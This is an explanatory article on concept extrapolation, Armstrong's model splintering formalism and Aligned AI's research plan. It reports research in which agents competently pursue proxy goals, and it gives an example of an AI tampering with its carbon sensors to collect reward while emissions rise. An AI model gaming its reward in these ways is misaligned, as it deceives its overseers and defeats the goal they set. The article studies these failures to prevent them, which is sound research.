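# Concept extrapolation and the company Aligned AI

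## Why training examples can leave an AI's goal ambiguous

Concept extrapolation is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values and intentions. An AI system learns its concepts and goals from a limited set of training situations, and under this proposal it should extend them safely to situations the training didn't cover. Stuart Armstrong, who originated the idea, was a senior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked on AI safety and risks to human survival (Filan 2022, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*). Rebecca Gorman collaborated with him on AI safety research before they founded the Oxford company Aligned AI to put such methods into use.

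The proposal addresses a problem that arises in ordinary machine learning. Training examples often fit more than one goal, so the trained system may act on a goal its developers never intended.

### Rewards, labels and distribution shift

To train a program to tell animals apart, a developer can collect photographs, label each with the animal's name, and let a neural network (a program with a great many adjustable numbers) change those numbers until its answers match the labels. Examples that come with the right answer are called labelled data. Unlabelled data are examples without the answer, and they are usually much easier to get because labelling takes people's time.

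In reinforcement learning, an AI system, called an agent, learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards, rather than by copying right answers supplied by the developer. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines the reward function as $R: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}$, which takes the environment's current state, the agent's action and the next state, and returns a real number. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action given what it observes, until the agent collects a lot of reward.

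Training uses a reward function to produce a policy. A developer can then use that policy in settings where no one computes a reward, and its behaviour there depends on whatever rule it learned in training. This makes it a little misleading to call the reward the agent's goal, as people often do.

Those places will usually differ from the training environment. A difference between the situations an AI was trained on and those it encounters later is called a distribution shift. For example, a diagnostic program trained on one hospital's scans undergoes a distribution shift when it is used at another hospital with different scanners and patients. Langosco and colleagues point out that in many applications it isn't feasible to collect training data that match what the system will encounter in use. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) go further in *Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer that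 Armstrong co-wrote. They hold that all machine learning models degrade in deployment because such shifts occur everywhere.

### Huskies on snow, lions in the desert

According to Thomas and Eli's 2022 survey of the field, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, Aligned AI's first concrete version of the problem used photographs of huskies and lions. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, is trained on a set in which every husky stands on snow and every lion in a desert. It can then label every training photograph correctly based on either the animal or the ground alone.

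| Photograph | In the training data? | Answer by animal | Answer by background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on snow | Yes | Husky | Husky |
| Lion in desert | Yes | Lion | Lion |
| Husky in desert | No | Husky | Lion |
| Lion on snow | No | Lion | Husky |

The two rules give the same answer for every picture in the training data but different answers for the two kinds of picture it lacks. Four rules based on these two features fit the data, since each missing kind can be labelled either way. One of them, for example, labels only huskies on snow as huskies and everything else as lions. Real photographs also differ in fur colour, brightness, camera angle and much else, so far more rules fit them.

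People know that the animal is the right thing to look at because of knowledge from outside the photographs. A developer who wanted to sort pictures by habitat could have used exactly the same training set, and for that developer the background rule would be correct.

Shah, Varma and colleagues describe the general case in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Training selects a function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, by its score on the training data. Problems can arise whenever two settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ both score well on the training data but produce different outputs on the test data. Distribution shift increases the risk because it introduces inputs on which the two settings give different outputs.

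More photographs of the same kind do not help, and a line of probability theory makes plain why. Write $A$ for the rule that goes by animal, $B$ for the rule that goes by background, and $D$ for the labelled photographs. Bayes' theorem gives the relative credibility of the two rules after seeing the data:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

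Both rules predict every label in $D$ perfectly, so the first fraction on the right equals 1 however many photographs $D$ contains. Training therefore doesn't change the odds between the two rules.

Testing on held-back photographs fails for the same reason if they come from the same source as the training photographs. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, retell an apocryphal story about a Pentagon project to spot tanks hidden in forests. The researchers took 100 photographs of trees with tanks behind them and 100 of trees alone, and locked half of each group in a vault. The tank photographs were taken on sunny days and the others on overcast ones. A system that had learned only to tell sunshine from cloud would have classified every photograph in the vault correctly.

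One labelled photograph of a husky on sand would logically be enough to separate the animal rule from the background rule, but it might not change what a network learns. In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. The agent learned to head for that corner and still went there after the experimenters moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner did not always lead to the cheese. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using the location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large.

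### Why a network settles on one rule without signalling doubt

If the labelled examples fit several rules equally well, something else must determine which rule the AI learns. In a neural network this is mostly inductive bias, the tendency of the architecture and training procedure to favour some solutions over others. Chance also plays a part, for example through the random numbers a network starts with, which Shah and colleagues mention.

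The most important bias here is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the easiest feature that fits the data. Franklin and colleagues illustrate it with an example similar to the husky one, using images of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. The simplest difference between the two groups is the background color, so a network may well learn to separate white from green, in which case it will fail on either animal in a new habitat. They also cite a medical classifier that seemed to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat it. Patients with chest drains have already been diagnosed, so the classifier was useless for the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

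A person can't always guess in advance which feature will be easiest for a network to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Nothing in the training favoured colour over shape. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, a count that excludes trials where the red line was in the agent's way.

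This ambiguity does not show up as low confidence in the output. A classifier computes a score for each label from the features it has learned to rely on. If a network has learned to tell huskies from lions by background, it will give a husky on sand a high score for "lion". The score reflects how clearly the picture meets the rule that the network learned. Ordinary training doesn't compute whether a different rule would have fit the examples equally well, so it gives the developer no measure of the ambiguity.

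Running the training several times and comparing the results may not expose the ambiguity, because the same bias acts on every run. Langosco and colleagues repeated their training with different random starting points and found the same unintended behaviour each time.

### Skilful behaviour towards the wrong goal

An agent that acts on the wrong rule can do something worse than misread a photograph. Goal misgeneralisation is the failure in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its designer intended. The goal it pursues instead is called a proxy goal, and it earned the same reward as the intended goal in training.

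Shah and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, use a single agent to show how pursuing the wrong goal differs from incompetence. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape and must visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. It gets positive reward for each correct sphere and negative reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. In one test, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down. The agent lost its competence, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. In another test, they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent steered around obstacles as well as before, but it followed the anti-expert from one wrong sphere to the next and kept collecting negative reward, which it could observe the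 whole time.

The competent agent did worse than it would have by doing nothing or moving at random, which usually earns a reward of 0 or 1 in this environment. Langosco and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent that has lost its competence poses only a risk of accidents, whereas one that competently pursues a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

The reward function here was correct. It rewarded the agent only for visiting the spheres in the right order. Goal misgeneralisation therefore differs from the better-known problem of specification gaming, in which the designer writes a flawed objective and the agent exploits the flaw. Checking the reward function more carefully would not have caught the error, because "visit the spheres in order" and "follow your partner" earned the same reward throughout training.

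An agent can also learn a proxy goal that only roughly matches the intended goal in training. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect the agent and destroy monsters on contact. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, yet it kept collecting shields and so gathered fewer apples. Training did contain the information needed to learn a better goal, since the agent never earned a point for picking up a shield. But over 25 steps, valuing shields for their own sake barely lowered its score. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, some of them free of monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

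The same thing can happen with a language model without further training. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which it evaluates a sum after asking the user for the values of the unknown variables. Each dialogue had exactly two unknowns. Given a new sum with one unknown or three, the model asked the right questions. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The ten dialogues were equally consistent with asking for whatever is unknown and with asking at least one question before answering.

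The word "goal" here describes how the systems behave. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor any desire to pursue it. Most of the examples are toy systems, and the researchers designed three of their five by hand to produce the failure. They found the others, including the spheres agent, "in the wild". The experiments therefore show that the failure can occur even when the reward function is correct, but they give little idea of how often it occurs in systems that people use. More varied training fixed the shield collector, but its designers knew which variety to add, and nobody has a full list of the situations a deployed system will meet.

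Armstrong gives an example in which the ambiguous goal is a human value. An AI that learns about happiness from videos of happy people might conclude that it should make people happy, or that its developers want more such videos. The second conclusion fits the training better. He argues that the AI would be safer if it still considered the first possibility and pursued both goals.

### Ambitious value learning and the turn to narrower aims

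One response is ambitious value learning, the attempt to have an AI learn the whole of human values well enough to act on them without further correction. Rohin Shah, later first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, defined it more technically in *What is ambitious value learning?*, part of a series of posts from late 2018, as inferring a utility function (a rule that scores possible courses of events) from human behaviour and then maximising it. An AI that imitated people would at best match human performance, but one that had learned what people care about could pursue it more capably than they do.

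Shah examined the idea assuming unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including data on how people would behave in simulated worlds with false memories of their lives. He noted that these assumptions set aside several practical problems, including distribution shift. A commenter doubted that even these assumptions were enough, because people undergo distribution shifts too. Someone with different life experiences may end up with different values, so behavior across the simulations might not fit one consistent utility function.

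By then many alignment researchers were turning to narrower aims, mainly because it is hard to infer values from behaviour at all. To do better than people do, an AI has to separate what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah's recap from November 2018, reports that no method can infer both from behaviour without additional assumptions. A specific theory of human error is one such assumption, but Shah expected any such theory to be wrong because people are so complicated. In the comments on his opening post, he called ambitious value learning difficult and "probably not what we should be aiming for". *Ambitious Value Learning* (Garriga Alonso, 2019), an announcement for a Cambridge reading group, already described it as the "traditional" research agenda, and as almost the only option for anyone who pictures an AI as pursuing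 long-term goals; Shah's series challenged it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) has a narrower aim, which is to create agents that behave in accordance with their user's intentions, and its approach begins by learning a reward function from feedback. Such an agent doesn't need a complete account of human values before it starts work, and its user can go on correcting it.

Armstrong kept working on the older problem. Shah's recap of the approaches researchers were still pursuing includes one that tries to get around the difficulty by looking at the internal structure of human planning. Under that approach, Shah credits many of Armstrong's posts with tackling some aspect of the question. This work led Armstrong to what he would call model splintering, in which a model's concepts break down when the world moves outside the conditions in which people defined them.

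## From inferring human preferences to model splintering, 2018 to 2021

Inverse reinforcement learning methods are meant to let an AI learn what people want by estimating the reward function behind their behaviour. Most of these methods assume that people act optimally, or with only random errors. But people also make systematic mistakes, and these methods can mistake those for preferences.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what an AI could infer about a person's preferences if it assumed nothing about how rational that person is. They did this work at the Future of Humanity Institute. They concluded that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, and that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

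### Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner captures all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. To rule out lack of data as a problem, they assume that the AI already knows the person's policy perfectly and only has to find the right pair.

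If a person always chooses tea when offered tea or coffee, at least three pairs produce this behaviour, and they imply very different ways for an AI to help that person.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Person chooses | Helpful AI would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea | Coffee |
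| Indifferent: picks tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

The same construction works for any policy. Let $R_\pi(s,a)$ be 1 if $a$ is the action that $\pi$ takes in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so $p_g(R_\pi) = \pi$. The negative of a planner follows the rule $-p(R) = p(-R)$, and the two minus signs therefore cancel:

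$$-p_g(-R_\pi) = p_g(R_\pi) = \pi$$

The indifferent planner $p_\pi$ returns the policy $\pi$ for every reward function, including the one that is zero everywhere. This proves the general theorem that for any policy and any reward function, some planner returns that policy when given that reward function.

The photographs of huskies and lions were ambiguous in a similar way, but one labelled photograph of a husky on sand would in principle have distinguished the two rules. Watching the tea drinker for longer doesn't help, because all three pairs predict the same choice every time.

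The AI can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy either. Define the regret of a policy $\pi$ for a reward function $R$ as the value lost by following $\pi$ instead of the best policy for $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues:

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

For any policy the AI follows, there is a reward function under which that policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible case. A person's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, so the person's own might be that one.

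### Why simplicity does not help

Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. By this measure, "she likes tea and picks what she likes" would be preferred if it had a shorter program than the odd alternatives.

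It doesn't, and the argument is short. Start from any compatible pair $(p, R)$, including the correct one. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives the policy $\pi$. A few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into the indifferent pair $(p_\pi, 0)$, so for some small constant $c$

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \leq K(p, R) + c$$

The other two degenerate pairs, $(p_g, R_\pi)$ and $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, are just as easy to build from $\pi$, so all three are close to the simplest possible explanation. A program for $(p, R)$ needs only two extra minus signs to become a program for $(-p, -R)$, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's real reward function from its negative.

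The correct pair is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to contain a precise account of human bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to get such differences right. It would also contain judgements about what counts as a mistake, which vary between cultures and individuals. People even change their answers about their own values when an interviewer changes the order of the questions.

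Armstrong and Mindermann label this last step a conjecture, but the main conclusion doesn't seem to need it. If the correct pair were only as simple as the degenerate ones, the AI still couldn't use simplicity to choose between them. The choice of programming language is a more serious qualification, because someone could design a language in which the string "0" encodes the correct pair and every rival takes a very long program. The proofs therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one in which the few operations above are short, though there is no settled definition of "reasonable".

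People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so the result does not show that inferring preferences is impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No one could have derived these beliefs from observation alone. For example, the assumption that people mostly choose drinks they like would rule out the anti-rational tea drinker. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise. An AI also needs such premises to infer preferences, and its designers have to supply them.

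### A research agenda for building a utility function

Armstrong tried to supply them in 2019 in version 0.9 of a research agenda for synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) described it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning that leaves most of the inference to the AI. The designers build in the assumptions, the definitions, the method for learning preferences and the process for combining them.

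People constantly imagine actions and events and judge them better or worse, usually varying only a few things and leaving the rest of the world vague. Armstrong's approach builds on these limited judgements, which are made inside a person's own mental model and are called partial preferences. Its central normative assumption is that they count as evidence of what the person wants. If the tea drinker imagines a cup of coffee and dislikes the thought, that counts against the indifferent planner, even though her outward behaviour fits it perfectly. Armstrong thought designers would have to build this understanding of other minds into an AI deliberately. People have it by instinct, and instinctive abilities tend to be very hard to spell out for a machine.

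Partial preferences contradict each other and leave many situations uncovered, so the agenda needs a procedure for combining them into one utility function. Armstrong applied the procedure to a simple artificial agent in *Full toy model for preference learning*, and doing so made him suspect there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the agenda's. People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wishes he didn't want cigarettes. In his condensed summary, Armstrong acknowledges that these remain to be dealt with "somehow".

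The agenda also covers only one person at a time. *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers the obvious next step, weighting each person's utility function by the intensity of their preferences and adding the results. Armstrong saw arguments against this, one being that many preferences concern how other people live, such as the wish to spread a religion or to secure basic rights for others.

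Commenters doubted whether the resulting utility function would be safe to maximise. Armstrong had considered an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. He argued that most people's partial preferences clearly don't endorse total loneliness, and that a very intelligent AI would see this at least as clearly as people do. One commenter objected that the synthesis procedure seemed to be separate from the AI and to run before it, so the AI's intelligence couldn't correct a bad result. The commenter later came to understand that the designers would define an ideal version of the synthesis and the AI would use its intelligence to approximate it, but then asked why anyone should trust the ideal version. Armstrong replied that much of the agenda was an argument for trusting it. His defence depends heavily on the definition being right, since computing a mistaken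 definition more accurately doesn't make an AI safer.

A later critique, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), challenges the general practice of treating human values as preferences that a utility function can represent. On this view, preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and some values may have no common scale. If that is right, even a better way of combining partial preferences would produce a utility function that could not fully represent human values.

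### When the concepts themselves change

Even a good utility function is written in terms of concepts, such as pain or loneliness, and an AI's concepts will change as it learns more. In 2020 Armstrong wrote that he had become convinced that one problem arose in many areas of AI safety. Someone states a goal or a safety idea in terms of one imperfect model of the world, and then the AI or its designers move to another imperfect model in which the goal or idea no longer works or no longer has a clear meaning. He called this model splintering.

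Armstrong asked readers to imagine that Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. People in a culture of honour would have felt that the word named one definite thing, but it has since split into several concepts, including reputation, integrity, chastity, vengeance and nobility of soul. Telling Homer to use modern concepts instead would not solve the problem, because those will splinter too. Happiness today goes along with health, friends, a continuous memory and a sense of identity. An AI could create worlds in which these separate, and Armstrong thought people would then have to choose whether the word "happiness" still applied, because there would be no fact to discover.

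His formalism describes such changes in general terms. A generalised model is a triple

$$M = (F, E, Q)$$

where $F$ is a set of features, $E$ a set of environments and $Q$ a probability distribution. The companion post *Model splintering formalism* defines each part. A feature is a label together with a set of possible values, such as "temperature" with the positive numbers. It can take several values at once, as the frequency of white light does, or none, as with the height of white light. An environment is a combination of feature values that the model covers. For Newtonian mechanics, $E$ would leave out extreme speeds and energies. $Q$ allows predictions of some facts from others.

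A model $M^* = (F^*, E^*, Q^*)$ is a refinement of $M$ if it covers everything $M$ covered and predicts at least as well. To compare them, Armstrong uses a map $q$ from a part of the new environments, $E^*_0$, onto the old ones. It usually works by forgetting the extra detail. Now suppose someone has defined a reward function $R$ in the old model. A refactoring of $R$ is a reward function $R^*$ in the new model that agrees with it wherever the old model applied:

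$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)) \quad \text{for every } e^* \in E^*_0$$

This equation does not constrain $R^*$ outside $E^*_0$, so there are usually a great many refactorings. Armstrong calls a refactoring natural if it is suitably simple. The refinement splinters $R$ if there is no natural refactoring or more than one. A feature splinters if a reward function that only checks the feature's value splinters, and a model splinters if at least one of its features does.

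### Gases, masses, bleggs and rubes

The ideal gas law relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$, temperature $T$ and amount $n$ of a gas through a constant $k$:

$$PV = nkT$$

These four quantities are the model's features, and its environments are rooms and tubes near standard temperature and pressure, where the law holds well for every gas. The later van der Waals equation adds two numbers that differ from gas to gas, $a$ for the attraction between molecules and $b$ for the space that a given amount of them takes up:

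$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nkT$$

In the old model, a litre of gas under standard conditions was a single environment. In the new model, it corresponds to several environments, such as a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen, and $q$ maps them all back to the original environment by dropping the type of gas. The new model also covers conditions in which the old law fails.

This is a refinement, but it need not splinter anything. A machine with the goal of keeping a gas at 300 kelvin can carry on as before, since temperature still makes sense in the new model. Shah used the word more loosely when he summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, in *AN 115 AI safety research problems in the AI GA framework*. He counted the division of one litre of gas into litres of particular gases as splintering. Under Armstrong's definition, the division counts only if it leaves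 the goal with no single natural continuation.

Armstrong gives total rest mass as an example of a physical concept that does splinter, in the move from Newtonian mechanics to special relativity. In Newtonian mechanics, the mass of a box of gas is the sum of the masses of its parts. In relativity, the motion of the molecules adds to the rest mass of the whole box, so "total rest mass" could mean the rest mass of the box or the sum of the rest masses of its parts.

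For everyday categories, Armstrong borrowed an example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A factory handles bleggs and rubes. Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that don't glow and contain palladium. A person who thinks only of colour rewards an AI for counting red objects. The AI also detects shape, texture and glow, so many rules fit its training. One rule he gives adds 1 for a cube, 0.5 for smooth and 0.5 for dark, then subtracts 1 for red. It scores every ordinary rube and blegg correctly, even though it penalises the colour the person meant to reward.

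| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 2 |

As long as the factory contains only ordinary rubes and bleggs, the extra features don't splinter the reward. Adding shades of purple wouldn't splinter it either, if each shade belonged to only one kind of object. But a single furred rube is enough to splinter it, even among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs.

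A strict definition would find splintering everywhere. The rule "Count red objects, except for this particular rube" also agrees with the training data, so even one more ordinary rube would create a disagreement between rules. Only the requirement that rules be natural excludes such exceptions, and Armstrong acknowledged that his definition relied on "caveats and weaselly terms" such as "simply" and "approximately". He suggested measuring degrees of splintering instead of giving a yes or no. The formalism identifies what needs judging but does not determine which rules are natural.

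The order of the steps also matters. Suppose the AI starts with colour as its only feature, then moves from the training objects to a larger set in which colour and shape vary independently, and only later learns about shape. "Count red" carries over naturally at each step. But if the AI compares its final model directly with its training, it finds that the reward might have been for red objects or for cubes. Armstrong concluded that an AI should always check for splintering against its training model rather than its most recent one. This comparison could show that the AI had left its training conditions even if the change involved a feature no one had noticed during training, such as the metal inside the objects. The AI could then ask people for guidance, or act more cautiously the more its reward had splintered.

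### From finding preferences to extending them

Armstrong contrasted this approach with attempts to define an ideal model and approximate it. One such ideal is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its observations. AIXI would move from classical to quantum physics by shifting probability between programs, as it does after any observation, and its calculations would not show that its goal might need attention. Armstrong argued that morality has no ideal to approximate yet, because nobody has a complete moral system in a form a programmer could use. People have partial rules and some sense of what makes a good extension of them, and a few reasonable extensions might be enough.

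The defence of the 2019 agenda rested on an AI approximating an ideal synthesis of what a person wants. The 2020 post instead asks what should happen to a preference when the concepts in it break down. Armstrong kept the synthesis procedure, but presented it as one way for an AI to handle several natural refactorings. He also distinguished between preferences that people haven't fully described and new cases about which they have no settled preference. An AI can ask for more feedback about the first, but feedback isn't enough for the second, and the AI needs some other way to resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* give the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Those loyalties were compatible then, but Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in 1991, and asking the man in 1985 might not have revealed which loyalty he would put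 first.

One commenter on the 2020 post disputed the connection with distribution shift. Suppose a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs has learned to sort animals by colour. A white cat is outside its training distribution, but the classifier's features and probabilities are unchanged, so it hasn't refined any model. The commenter suggested that distribution shift happens to a system, whereas splintering is something the system does to itself. Armstrong asked why the difference mattered if the same remedies might work for both. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention, because distribution shift calls for a better environment or better detection, while splintering calls for changes to the learning system. Armstrong said he was most interested in what an agent could do for itself once it suspected trouble, ideally without anyone switching it off.

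The formalism can accommodate the white cat, since a larger set of environments with the same features counts as a refinement. But the commenter had found a real gap, because the formalism doesn't explain how to give a classifier that has learned only colour a second interpretation of its task to compare with the first.

The same commenter proposed defining rewards only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, whose meaning stays fixed when the rest of the model changes. That would prevent this kind of splintering but risk another failure that Armstrong discusses in the post, where an AI learns to maximise the signal from its detectors instead of the thing they detect. The commenter also warned that no measure of uncertainty would catch every dangerous situation. Armstrong replied that he was thinking about how to automate navigating such situations, and that detection within this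 process would be a matter of degree.

Another reader questioned whether the natural extension is always the right one. Suppose the factory manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave them alone, but "sort every rube except this one" is the kind of unnatural rule the definition excludes. The reader thought deferring to people might solve this, provided the AI tracked enough of the world to know when to ask.

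In 2021 Armstrong developed the mathematics further in *Generalised models*, a short sequence of posts. He replaced the map $q$ with relations that can link any environment in one model to any number of environments in another, so one model no longer has to be better than the other. He also recast the framework as a category, which in mathematics is a collection of objects and the connections between them. He wasn't fully convinced of category theory's value as a tool, but told a commenter that the exercise had shown him how general relations could connect different models.

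*Reward splintering for AI design* returns to why splintering is more serious for a goal than for a description. Someone might decide that people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, don't have "true happiness". In a description, this merely divides one concept into two. But if happiness is an AI's goal, the AI may then freely sacrifice these people's happiness to other ends. Armstrong wanted the AI to consult people at first about how to extend such concepts, and later to extend them on its own in situations where people could no longer guide it. Where even people's meta-preferences left several extensions open, he suggested it adopt a conservative mixture of them all.

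## Concept extrapolation as a plan for alignment, 2021 to 2022

By 2022 Armstrong and Gorman had named the remedy for model splintering "concept extrapolation", which means safely extending a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context to a more general one. They used "value splintering" for the case that matters most for safety, in which a value or reward function fails because the concepts behind it have splintered, and "value extrapolation" for concept extrapolation applied to values and reward functions.

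Franklin and colleagues illustrate value splintering with an AI that has to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and gets its reward from a network of sensors. As long as the AI can change the readings only by changing the air, its reward matches its goal. If it finds a way to interfere with the sensors, it can collect its full reward while carbon dioxide rises. Successful value extrapolation would keep the AI's goal tied to the air rather than the sensor readings. They hold that every concept outside mathematics can splinter, because it refers to a collection of correlated features and the correlations can fail. That claim may be too strong for some concepts in physics, such as electric charge, but it fits happiness, harm and most other concepts that an AI's goals would involve.

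In a 2022 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Armstrong pointed out that an AI doesn't have to extrapolate every concept it has, only those on which people's values depend. Hardly anyone values the blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions, for its own sake, so an AI doesn't need to extrapolate that concept.

### Extending concepts instead of people

Concept extrapolation is easily confused by name with coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as an aim for a very advanced AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky introduces volition with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly guesses that it is in box A will choose A, but in a sense wants B. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*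 lists three ways the procedure improves on the actual person: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more reflectivity, which includes self-knowledge and to some degree self-control.

When a reader asked what had changed since Yudkowsky's proposal, Armstrong answered that coherent extrapolated volition extrapolates the person and then derives the values from that idealised person. Concept extrapolation extends features from one model of the world to another, and an AI could begin doing that without knowing any psychology, or even that people exist. With diamonds, for example, the AI would have to work out what counts as a diamond in circumstances that the first people to collect them never encountered. Armstrong starts from the idea that these people's preferences were clear in their own circumstances.

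Armstrong also distrusted idealisation, because a process that keeps improving a person might drift into a bad state and stay there. But his proposal comes closer to Yudkowsky's when the AI has to choose between extensions. The options he listed for Filan include idealising human feedback in ways that people would accept, and fitting people's everyday values to their meta-preferences. Either would partly bring back Yudkowsky's idea of an improved person.

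### The plan step by step

Armstrong described his plan in pieces, in posts and in the interview. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. The AI notices that features which went together in training have come apart.
2. It generates several extensions of its goal, each compatible with the training data.
3. It chooses one, or acts in a way that does reasonably well by all of them.
4. It asks a person where the choice matters.
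5. It repeats the process as its model of the world changes.

His example for investors was a retail chain that trains its security cameras to detect shoplifters. If the shoplifters in its recordings mostly belong to one ethnic group or wear one style of clothing, the system may learn to detect that trait instead. Under the plan, the system would form separate classifiers for shoplifting, ethnic group and clothing, and then get clarification on which one was intended.

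If the AI can't choose, Armstrong suggested that it maximise a conservative mix of the candidate reward functions, for example the sum of their logarithms:

$$R = \log R_1 + \log R_2$$

The AI that learned from videos of happy people, and is unsure whether its goal is the people ($R_1$) or the videos ($R_2$), shows why the logarithms matter. Suppose it devotes a share $x$ of its resources to people and the rest to videos, and videos yield ten times as much reward per unit of resources, so $R_1 = x$ and $R_2 = 10(1-x)$. The plain sum $R_1 + R_2$ is largest at $x = 0$, so the AI would make only videos. The sum of the logarithms is largest at $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$, however much reward videos yield per unit. It falls without limit as either reward approaches zero, so the AI never abandons the people, although half the resources are wasted. Armstrong nonetheless told Filan that this kind of mix was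 more of a placeholder than a full method.

He said much the same about asking a person. He called it a stopgap for present systems, which are much less intelligent than people, and said it wouldn't work in the end. A commenter on one of his posts pointed out a problem that might come sooner. An image classifier can show someone the pictures it is unsure about, but an advanced AI might be unsure about an abstract concept that nobody knows how to display. The AI could work out how to put the question itself, but only if its designers had already given it the goal of getting an honest answer. Asking would then no longer be an independent check on the AI's goals.

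For the last step, Franklin and colleagues consider it essential to keep retraining the system on new data while it is in use, which they call continual learning. New data would only partly help, because more footage from the shop could show that the clothing and theft don't always occur together, but unless someone labels it, it won't show which of the two the shop wants to detect.

### Necessary and almost sufficient

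In his February 2022 announcement, *Why I’m co-founding Aligned AI*, Armstrong called value extrapolation necessary for AI alignment and almost sufficient. In March Armstrong, in *We’re Aligned AI, AMA*, described it as the core problem holding back AI safety research. He had set out most of the argument in 2021, in reply to people who hoped to make a powerful AI safe first and give it human values afterwards. Their test case was an AI that puts two strawberries, identical down to the level of cells, on a plate and does nothing else of consequence. His argument that even this AI needs human values runs roughly as follows:

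1. A powerful AI that acts in the world will have side effects. Even the knowledge that it exists changes what people do.
2. Its designers want it to avoid side effects that are large or dangerous.
3. Only human values settle which side effects those are. Suppose the AI's work slightly unbalances the Earth, which will noticeably alter the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be trivial in comparison.
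4. The AI therefore needs human values to weigh the side effects of even a modest task.
5. Some of its options lead to situations that people have never judged, and it has to evaluate these if only to avoid them.
6. It therefore has to extend human values beyond the cases people have given it.

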